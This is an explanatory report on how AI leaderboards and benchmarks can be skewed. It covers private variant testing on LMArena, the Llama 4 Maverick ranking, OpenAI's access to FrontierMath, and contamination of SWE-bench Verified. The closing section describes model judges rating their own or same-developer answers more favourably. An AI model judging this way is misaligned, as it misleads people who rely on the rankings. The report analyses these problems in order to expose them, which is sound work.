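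A score is only an estimate, because Arena has a limited number of votes for each model. A battle between two equal models is like the toss of a fair coin. After *n* such battles, the natural logarithm of *s* has a standard error of 2/√*n*, according to an appendix by Singh and colleagues. One unit on that scale is about 174 points, so

standard error ≈ 347/√*n* points.

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true score. It is about 11 points after 1,000 battles and 6 points after 3,000. If one model wins three times in four, the error is about 15% larger, because lopsided matchups provide less information.

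Arena now publishes both a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's position when all models are ordered by score. The rank spread is the range of positions the model could hold, given every model's margin of error. A few points gained by chance can therefore improve a model's raw rank while leaving it well within its previous spread.

### A test that only the developer sees

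Meta's private models in early 2025 had code names such as "goose", "jerky" and "deep-inertia". Once a private model's score has settled, Arena sends the score to the developer and removes the model. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, the developer also received a sample of up to 20% of the votes.

Testing several variants and releasing only the winner is called best-of-N selection. Companies that sell bonds can similarly approach several rating agencies and use the most favourable rating, which is called ratings shopping.

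When a developer privately tests several models and picks the top scorer, the winning score reflects both luck and quality. Most of the dispute about private testing is over whether it is more like a student taking ten versions of the same exam and reporting only her best mark, which overstates her ability, or a school giving ten students one exam and sending the top scorer to a competition. In the second case, the school has probably found one of its best students, though her mark may also be a little lucky.

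### Who was testing

Arena removes private battles from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues had to look for private tests by running their own battles. From January to March 2025, their program started about 150 battles a day on Arena and asked the anonymous models who they were. If a model answered that it was Llama, trained by Meta, they counted it as Meta's. The program always voted for a tie, and Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these battles should not have affected the ranking.

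The researchers found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon in the main ranking, and none from an academic laboratory. Meta had another 16 in Arena's separate ranking for models that can read images. These counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers could not identify the makers of 14 other models. The counts also probably overstate how much Meta usually tests compared with its rivals, because the study period included the run-up to the Llama 4 launch.

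The researchers combined this sample with Arena's public records and battle data that Arena had given Cohere. The combined data included about 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers.

The study's lead authors also have a conflict of interest, because they work for Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They began asking questions after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. They disclose this and list the code names they found so that other developers can correct any errors. Their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

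Cohere also tried private testing itself. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of its model Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena correctly objected that the first pair of scores had overlapping margins of error, ranging from 18 to 27 points. With margins of that size, two identical copies should score at least 17 points apart about three times in ten. But chance still put the copies five places apart, and a developer could have published the higher score. Chance is less likely to explain the second pair's 38-point gap. If the margins were similar, a gap that large would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred, so voters probably did prefer one variant.

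### Was the testing open to everyone?

LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment. It had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It said large companies tested more models because they built more of them. LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

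This reply answers the charge that the policy was secret better than the charge that access was unequal. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers could test several variants, so the existing policy evidently did not make this clear. Singh and colleagues say that they learned of the practice only in conversations with Arena's organisers from November 2024, and that Cohere's private tests were part of their own experiment. A small laboratory that had read the policy could have known that private testing existed without knowing that rivals were testing dozens of variants.

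LMArena also pointed to its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. In April 2025, however, it ranked an experimental version of Llama 4 that differed from the one people could download. Even when LMArena followed the policy, developers could use unpublished scores to decide which model to release, although they were not removing scores the public had already seen.

### Luck and real differences

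The 100-point figure comes from a simulation. Singh and colleagues drew the scores of imaginary variants from a bell curve centred on 1200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants from 1 to 50. LMArena pointed out that the simulation used no actual votes and that the result depended on the spread of scores the researchers chose.

The reported gain also changed as the researchers revised the paper. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, responds to a claim of 100 points from 20 variants. An appendix to the revised paper gives 50 points from 20 variants, while the main text still gives about 100 from ten. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require only about 27.

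Arena arrived at its figure of about 11 points with a simulation that started from real votes but assumed that all the variants were identical, so only luck could make their scores differ. In its note, Arena argues that the critics confused luck with real differences between variants, and that real differences are not a problem because helping to select the best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

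The same rule applies to both cases. If the measured scores of *N* variants follow a bell curve, the highest will on average exceed the mean by 0.56 standard deviations for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

If a developer tests 27 identical variants, each in 3,000 battles, their scores will differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The best will score about 2.0 × 6.3, or 13 points, above their true score.

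Now suppose that the variants' true scores differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Luck adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The squares of the two standard deviations add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. The best of 27 variants will score about 42 points above the mean.

| Variants tested | Gain from luck alone, 1,000 battles each | Gain from luck alone, 3,000 battles each | Total gain if true scores have a standard deviation of 20, 3,000 battles each |
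|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 32 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 42 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 47 |

Most of the 42 points reflect a real preference among Arena's voters for the chosen variant. Real differences between variants account for 400 of the 440 units of variance in their scores, or 91%, and on average the same share of the winner's lead is real. The developer therefore gains about 38 points from finding a better variant and about 4 from luck.

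In Cohere's two experiments, one place in the ranking corresponded to between three and four points. At that rate, 13 points would be worth about four places and 42 points about 12. This is only a rough guide, because the gaps between models may differ elsewhere in the ranking.

### What fresh votes can remove

According to LMArena, the advantage from private testing "quickly goes to zero" because new visitors keep voting after a model's release. The part due to luck does shrink toward zero, but how quickly depends on how LMArena treats the private votes. If it pools 3,000 private votes with 3,000 fresh ones, half of the 13 points due to luck will remain. After about 27,000 fresh votes, roughly one point would remain.

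Dropping the private votes would remove the luck immediately, but the margin of error would be larger until enough new votes came in. Arena can do this. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in four rankings, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The entry does not give a reason.

The other 38 points will stay as more votes arrive, because new voters will like the chosen variant for the same reasons earlier voters did. Arena has a good case that this selection is useful, since users benefit when a developer with 27 candidates releases the one people like most.

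But this defence has two problems. The first is that people also use the ranking to compare developers. Suppose one company's variants are on average 30 points better than its rival's. The company picks one to release without testing it on Arena, while the rival tests 27 and releases the top scorer. The rival's model will score about 12 points higher. It really is about 8 points better, so the ranking is nearly right about the two released models, but it is misleading about which company builds better models.

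The second problem is that Arena's voters do not represent everyone who uses AI. Singh and colleagues note that the site limited requests to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents, and that software developers are overrepresented among its visitors. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A variant chosen to please these voters may be no better, or even worse, for a law firm.

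These calculations treat the opponents' scores as exact, ignore ties, and assume that every variant receives the same number of votes. They also compare the winner with a variant picked at random, so private testing on Arena adds less than 38 points if a developer's internal tests already identify the variants that voters like. A developer that learns from one round of tests before building the next batch could gain more. Meta's 27 models were probably not all versions of one model, because Llama 4 was a family of several.

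The least certain number is the standard deviation of 20 points, which comes from an illustration by Singh and colleagues. Cohere's two variants of Aya Vision 32B were 38 points apart, so 20 is not implausibly large, but one pair of models is too little evidence to be sure. Singh and colleagues' formula for the gain approximates the number of standard deviations as √(2 ln *N*). For 27 variants, this gives 2.57 instead of 2.0, which overstates the gain by more than a quarter.

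### Votes as training data

Private testing also gives the developer data to train on. When a company runs its own model for Arena, it receives every request that visitors send to that model. Developers whose models run on another company's computers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one private variant to 19.4% with three.

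By the study's estimates, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data over the whole period and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose licences may restrict their use, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models with fully open licences received 8.9%. LMArena complained that an earlier version had made open models look neglected by leaving out the open-weight group, and put the true share for all open models at 40.9%. The revised figures add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

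Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's newly released GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the researchers' program recorded. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. Its May 2025 policy gave new models a weight of 5 in the draw until they had 3,000 votes, the top ten a weight of 3, and most others a weight of 1.

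If these weights already applied in February, they explain part of the gap. They do not easily explain why another new model, an unreleased one from the start-up Reka, appeared in only five of 151 battles on its busiest day. Such small daily samples are unreliable, but a tenfold difference is still large. Extra battles make a model's score more precise and give the developer more data, but they do not directly raise the score.

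The data could help because some requests recur. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer might gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena conversations. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose the better answer.

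The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the two trained with it won 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had not made the model more knowledgeable.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard, a fixed test with an automated judge, is not the same as Arena. The researchers chose it because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation may not hold for a model trained on very similar requests, so the result does not show that a developer could double its share of the votes on Arena itself. The experiment also didn't test a training mixture with ordinary conversations from another source, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at conversation in general. The experiment is still good evidence that Arena data can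 improve a model's answers to Arena-style requests without improving its knowledge.

### Models that stopped playing

Finally, the researchers criticized how Arena treats old models. Arena had officially retired 47 of the 243 models, but the researchers found that 205 had appeared in ten or fewer battles on average between early March and late April 2025. Those 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and almost 90% of the open ones.

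Retiring a model can affect the scores of those that remain. The researchers simulated four models, A to D, while visitors' requests shifted from one kind of task to another. Model B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. If D was retired before the shift, B kept its early wins against D and avoided the later losses. The final ranking then put B and C too high and A and D too low.

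The win rates in this simulation are invented, and few real models would reverse so sharply. But the mix of requests to Arena did change. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left the battles early was not tested on the later mix of requests.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 in early April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmed Al-Dahle, said that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena. This score put it in second place. The version of Maverick that Meta released for public download was a different model from the one that earned the score.

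LMArena responded within days, saying that Meta should have made clear that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that model's battles, added the downloadable version to the ranking and promised to tighten its policies. By 12 April the downloadable version was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

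The conference version of the paper by Singh and colleagues links the episode to private testing without naming Meta. It describes a developer that privately tested 27 variants before one model appeared in second place. Only Meta and Arena know the other variants' scores, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the testing contributed to that placement.

Luck in the private tests is unlikely to explain anything close to a fall of 30 places. More votes would not have corrected the ranking either, since they would only have confirmed that voters liked the experimental model. The leaderboard lacked a check that the ranked model was the one people could use.

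Maverick's 32nd place does not prove that it was a poor model. The Decoder noted that score differences were often marginal and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking when Maverick was released.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its May 2025 policy required a "provisional" label only if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and removed the label after 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before release.

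Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps the preliminary label on a score until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but does not give a number. Applying the label more widely is an improvement, because luck can raise the top score even among two or three variants. But readers can no longer tell when a score will stop being preliminary, and the policy does not say whether the private votes remain in the final score.

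Arena's listing rules address the problem that Maverick exposed. A model qualifies if people can download it or use it through a public service or a documented programming interface. A developer may also release a model early on Arena if it publicly announces that general access will follow within two weeks and confirms in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

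These conditions would probably have stopped Meta from claiming second place with a model that nobody could download. However, the policy as worded requires the written confirmation only for early release on Arena, not when a developer tests a model privately and then launches it on its own service. In that case, Arena relies on new votes for the public version to reveal any difference from the one tested.

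Developers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days, or Arena will remove it. This stops a company from offering an expensive model for a week and then withdrawing it. Arena can still change or retire models in its battles, but it now records retired ones in a public list, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

The clause on unreleased models has changed less. Developers may test as many variants as Arena's system can handle and may withdraw a variant before its score settles. Arena reports these scores only to the developer. By contrast, tests of public models must run to the end, and Arena publishes the results.

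Arena's 2025 policy normally required 3,000 votes before a public model's score appeared, with an exception for scores that settled sooner. The 2026 policy requires at least 1,000 for both public and private tests, although Arena expects most models to receive more. With only 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points from luck alone.

Arena's sampling rules require every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models. Up to 80% of battles could therefore include an unreleased model. Arena promises in its policy that its calculations correct for uneven sampling, so that scores "remain unbiased". This correction accounts for how often models meet, but not for how a developer chose which model to release.

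Arena does correct other biases. In May 2026 it found that, in one new kind of battle, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier replies in the conversation. Both effects were visible in the votes Arena was counting, so it was able to correct for them by adding a term for each to its Bradley-Terry calculation. Best-of-N selection is harder to detect because the evidence is in the votes for variants that never reached the ranking. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, but an outsider cannot use them to find out how many variants a developer discarded.

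A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is undated but also covers agent mode, which has had a leaderboard since June 2026. It requires a model to be available worldwide and to come from the company that built it. Its rules on private testing are almost unchanged.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to set a public limit on how many a developer can test at a time, such as three. With the same assumptions as before, the best of three variants would gain about 18 points instead of 42. The limit would be less effective if a developer could test several groups of three in succession. Publishing the scores, or at least keeping a public register of private tests, would let readers see how many variants a developer tested to get a model's place.

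## What happens when a developer funds or builds the test?

Private testing lets a developer choose which of its models the public sees on Arena. A developer that funds or writes a benchmark may also influence the questions, read them before its rivals do, and run the test on its own computers as often as it likes.

FrontierMath is the best-documented case. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, its new reasoning model, had solved 25.2% of the benchmark's problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI publicly thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was involved.

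### How OpenAI's role became public

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot version of the math benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI, which needed OpenAI's permission under the agreement to name it publicly. Epoch AI says it asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. The FrontierMath paper therefore appeared without naming the funder. The paper's fifth version added a footnote thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI could read the problems.

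More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems and signed agreements to keep them confidential. Most assumed that only Epoch would use the problems. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the discussion site LessWrong that the contributors had not been informed. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell them.

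The contract explains only part of this silence. It did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, as long as Epoch did not name the company, but Epoch told only some of them.

Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the AI industry, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025). He wanted OpenAI to explain its business arrangements with Epoch and say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. *Fortune* magazine asked OpenAI about this but had received no answer when the article appeared on 21 January.

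### Who owned the problems and who could read them

OpenAI owned all 300 problems, including those in the later holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to give the questions or answers to anyone else.

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. The first three run from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4, which OpenAI commissioned later, consists of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact division for the original version, leaving out the 12 problems that Epoch had made public:

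| Part of the benchmark | Private problems | Questions OpenAI could read | Solutions OpenAI could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The holdout set did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's score. Besiroglu's apology mentioned a set unseen by OpenAI that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", which gave the impression that Epoch already had one. On 19 January Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it, according to a summary by bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user. Epoch was finalising the set later that month. It was probably ready by 28 February 2025, when all 300 problems were complete according to systems-analysis.ru.

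OpenAI had also promised verbally not to use the materials to train models. As Besiroglu described it, the promise did not cover other uses, such as testing unfinished models on the problems and changing the training in response to the scores.

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said more broadly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 "at all", and had not trained on any data derived from the benchmark or aimed at it. He said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed o3's training data, and looked at the scores only after choosing which version of o3 to announce. His account is plausible because o3 appeared only weeks after the benchmark did, but outsiders cannot check it. It covers only o1 and o3, and OpenAI has kept its access since.

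Glazer believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately. He added that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

### Epoch's own test of o3

Epoch published its result on 18 April 2025, shortly after OpenAI released o3 to the public. The released model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced in December.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and manage a long attempt) or given o3 more computing power for each problem than Epoch did. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

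The model was different too. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said the released o3 was a separate model "tuned for chat/product use" and smaller at every setting, according to a report carried by BusinessGhana. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI confirmed that the company had adjusted the public version for speed and cost. ARC Prize found that the December version scored 76% on its puzzles with limited computing power and 88% without the limit, so extra computing power alone can add many points.

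OpenAI had disclosed some of this at the time. Mark Chen, its research chief, said in December that o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a great deal of computing power while answering. OpenAI's published results also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch later found. But the higher score drew the attention, and the model that produced it was not for sale. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch's April test, better than o3.

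The gap between 10% and 25% is evidence that a score announced by the company that funded the benchmark needs an independent check on the product that customers can use. It is poor evidence that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI held the solutions to most of the problems, and a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 25%.

### Epoch's reforms and the errors it found

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they start work, and to publish the same information. On its FrontierMath page, Epoch now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and "has exclusive access to a subset", and links to a longer statement on conflicts of interest. This is accurate but understates OpenAI's access, which covers every question in Tiers 1–3 and most of their solutions. In Tier 4, Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions of 20 problems,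 whereas in the earlier tiers it had withheld only some solutions.

Epoch has also described the terms of its paid model evaluations. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied free computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result. It published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4 and disclosed next to it that network errors had spoiled eight of the 48 attempts, which Epoch generally had to mark as wrong.

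The quality of the problems turned out to be a larger difficulty. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The share had risen to 42% by the time Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June.

Readers had been drawing conclusions from the faulty version for more than a year. In an earlier study, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and found that the share of problems it had solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. Errors in the questions or answer key may explain part of this plateau, which looked like a limit on the model's ability.

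Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the order of the models stayed similar. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's access, because a model that had learned the old official answers would have learned the wrong ones too, and should have fallen relative to other models when Epoch corrected them.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, but its models did not lead the corrected benchmark at first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so that lead was about five problems. OpenAI was ahead again by September, when its GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's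 *AI in math*. OpenAI had privileged access to FrontierMath throughout, so it is hard to tell from either result how much that access helped.

### How access helps without training on the answers

A developer can benefit from having a benchmark on its own computers even if it never trains on a single answer.

Training a large model produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and the developer has to pick one to release. If the developer runs the benchmark on each and picks the top scorer, the published score will partly reflect luck, as with best-of-N selection on Arena. The choice will also favour whichever checkpoint happens to suit that test.

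The benefit is probably greater earlier in development. Researchers test many changes to their training methods on small models and need to know which ones work. Difficult, unpublished problems are good for this because they cannot have been in the models' training data. A developer with its own copy of the problems can score every experiment, while a rival learns only how its finished models did when Epoch tests them. Several critics of the FrontierMath arrangement considered this ability to score experiments more valuable than having the answers.

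A developer also benefits from knowing the test's format. The program that a model submits to FrontierMath must take no inputs and finish within 30 seconds, and a model that has used 660,000 tokens must submit an answer in its next message. A developer that knew these rules in advance could train its model on other mathematics problems in the same format, so that it lost no points by breaking them. Epoch now publishes the instructions and 12 sample problems, so this advantage has mostly gone. A developer that can read the private problems still knows which branches of mathematics they cover and what kinds of reasoning help solve them, and it could commission similar practice problems without copying any.

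Finally, a developer that can mark its own model learns the score before anyone else. It can then decide whether to publish a score, when to publish it, and how much computing power per problem the published result should use. Pipeline's affiliate similarly benefited from knowing how the dark pool judged its trades. By McAleese's account, OpenAI saw o3's score after choosing the version but before telling the public, so it could have had this advantage.

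### What a holdout set can detect

If a developer trains its model on the questions it can read, the model should score higher on those than on equally hard questions it has never seen. A venue can check for this by comparing the two scores.

Suppose a model solves 144 of 240 seen questions, or 60%, and 24 of 50 held-out questions, or 48%. The gap of 12 points looks suspicious. But when a model solves a share *p* of *n* questions, the standard error of its score is

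√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This gives standard errors of 3.2 points for the seen questions and 7.1 for the held-out ones. The squares of the two errors add, so the standard error of the gap is √(3.2² + 7.1²), or about 7.7 points. If the model had no advantage on the seen questions, a gap of 12 points or more in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

The gap would have to be about 15 points to flag a developer under the usual standard, which accepts one false alarm in twenty. The test would catch a cheat four times out of five if the true advantage were about 22 points. A holdout set of 50 questions can therefore expose a developer whose model has memorized the answers, but will usually miss an advantage of five or ten points. A larger holdout would help only to a limited extent. If Epoch split 290 questions into equal halves, the threshold would fall from 15 points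 to about 12.

In Epoch AI's results for Tiers 1–3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the rest. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in five. In Tier 4, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI could read, solving 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not. Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant, although the Tier 4 gap comes close, with about a 7% probability of arising by chance under an exact test.

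According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. These results are hard to explain by simple memorisation, because a model that had memorised 28 solutions would have solved more than seven of the problems. However, the results do not rule out a smaller advantage.

The comparison also works only if the two sets are equally hard. If Epoch happened to hold out harder problems, OpenAI's model would do worse on them even if access to the other set had not helped it. Running the same comparison on models from developers that have seen neither set would test for this. If Anthropic's and Google's models also drop by ten points on the held-out problems, those problems are harder. If only OpenAI's model drops, OpenAI's access is a more likely explanation.

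The economist Paul Romer had a more basic objection to the holdout in Tiers 1–3. OpenAI could read those questions but not the solutions, and Romer pointed out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a company can pay mathematicians to solve a problem. He compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam paper in advance and hires help to prepare the answers. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but the objection is sound, and the stricter rule in Tier 4 largely addresses it. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. Epoch tested the released version three months later, but not the version that had scored 25%.

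If a model is available for anyone to download, Epoch can test it without sending the questions to its developer. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, for this reason. It does not have that option with OpenAI's leading models, so even a fully secret holdout set has to pass through OpenAI's computers.

A holdout also cannot detect some of the advantages of access. If a developer uses the seen questions to improve its training methods, or trains on thousands of similar problems, its scores on seen and unseen questions will rise together. The improvement in mathematics may be real, but rivals did not have the same chance to prepare, so the ranking still favours the developer with access. A holdout does not address a developer's choice of when to announce its score, either.

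### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI tried a different design in September 2026. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems he considered important and difficult. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

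Because the problems are unsolved, there are initially no answers to buy or leak, which removes the conflict over answers. Everyone can read the problems and the code that runs the test, so no developer has a private copy to practise on. This protection will weaken as solutions appear and enter the training data of later models. Epoch plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest.

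The rules still involve choices that affect developers differently. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch tested before its release, solved two problems, while two other OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none. Epoch then gave only Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets. The total cost was over $220,000, and the number of problems solved rose to five. Epoch reported the extra solutions separately and left Astra's official score at 3%, which was the right decision because Anthropic's models had not had the same chance.

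### Tests that developers write themselves

OpenAI had a more direct role in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task gives a model a bug report from a real open-source project, and hidden tests check the model's fix. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, included many tasks with vague instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI worked with its creators, had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and published the best 500 in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted the benchmark partly for its own safety policy, because it regards the ability to do software work unaided as one sign of a risky model.

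Scores on the benchmark became standard in announcements of new models across the industry. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tasks were still faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of it. Epoch AI, which had earlier been confident that the share was between 5% and 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

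The other reason is that models had seen some of the answers in training, since both the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the instructions did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning described it as part of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some of the original fixes, in some cases word for word.

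A developer has a motive to abandon a test that a rival is winning. The 80.9% record on SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI cited as a sign of slowing progress belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI also used its own model to probe its competitors' models. But it published the evidence, its own model was among those caught, and Epoch reached a similar view of the benchmark. The case for dropping the test is therefore strong whatever OpenAI's motives were. OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, which comes from Scale AI, a company in which Meta has a stake.

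GDPval, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, tests models on office work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and human graders compared the models' work with that of a professional without knowing which was which. In OpenAI's own results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Google's model also lost to a rival's in August 2025, when OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess tournament of Google's Game Arena and Gemini 2.5 Pro came third.

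These results are evidence against the simplest suspicion, that a developer designs a test its own model is certain to win and hides any other result. OpenAI could have delayed GDPval until it had a stronger model, but it chose to publish.

These results are weaker evidence about the choice of tasks. A builder's model can come second on a test that still suits it, if it would have come fourth on a more neutral one. To find out, someone would have to compare the model's rank on the builder's test with its rank on similar tests by others. A builder also influences what the industry works on next. OpenAI published 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks and kept the rest, so it can study its model's failures on a much larger set than its rivals can. The builder hasn't had time to do this before the first result, so later results may be more flattering. Google's models led the Game Arena's chess ranking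 six months after that third place.

Losing on its own benchmark can even be good publicity for a developer, because a benchmark is easier to trust when a rival comes first, and other venues are more likely to adopt it, as Artificial Analysis did with GDPval. That is a reason to check each new result on a developer's own test rather than assume from the first one that the test will always be fair.

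Cognition's position with FrontierCode is somewhat different because it sells coding agents. It may have less interest in which large developer ranks first than in what kind of programming the test rewards. A benchmark that rewards the work its agents do best would help its sales even if another company's model ranked first.

### When a ranked model is the judge

The language models that grade Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval may rate their own output more highly than an impartial judge would, a bias called self-preference.

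A model shows self-preference when it rates its own work more favorably than people do. A high mark alone does not prove this, because the work may be good. Suppose human graders compare answers from models A and B and prefer each half the time. If A judges the same comparisons and picks its own answers 58% of the time, its self-preference is eight percentage points. On the scale that Arena uses, winning 58% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of about 56 points.

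In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) used this kind of comparison. They collected more than 5,000 requests and answers that human experts had rated, and had nine language models rate them too. After allowing for the quality of the answers, they found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically gave their own answers higher scores. Both also favoured other models from the same developer. The second finding matters more for rankings, because a venue can easily stop a model from rating its own answers but still let it rate answers from its developer's other models.

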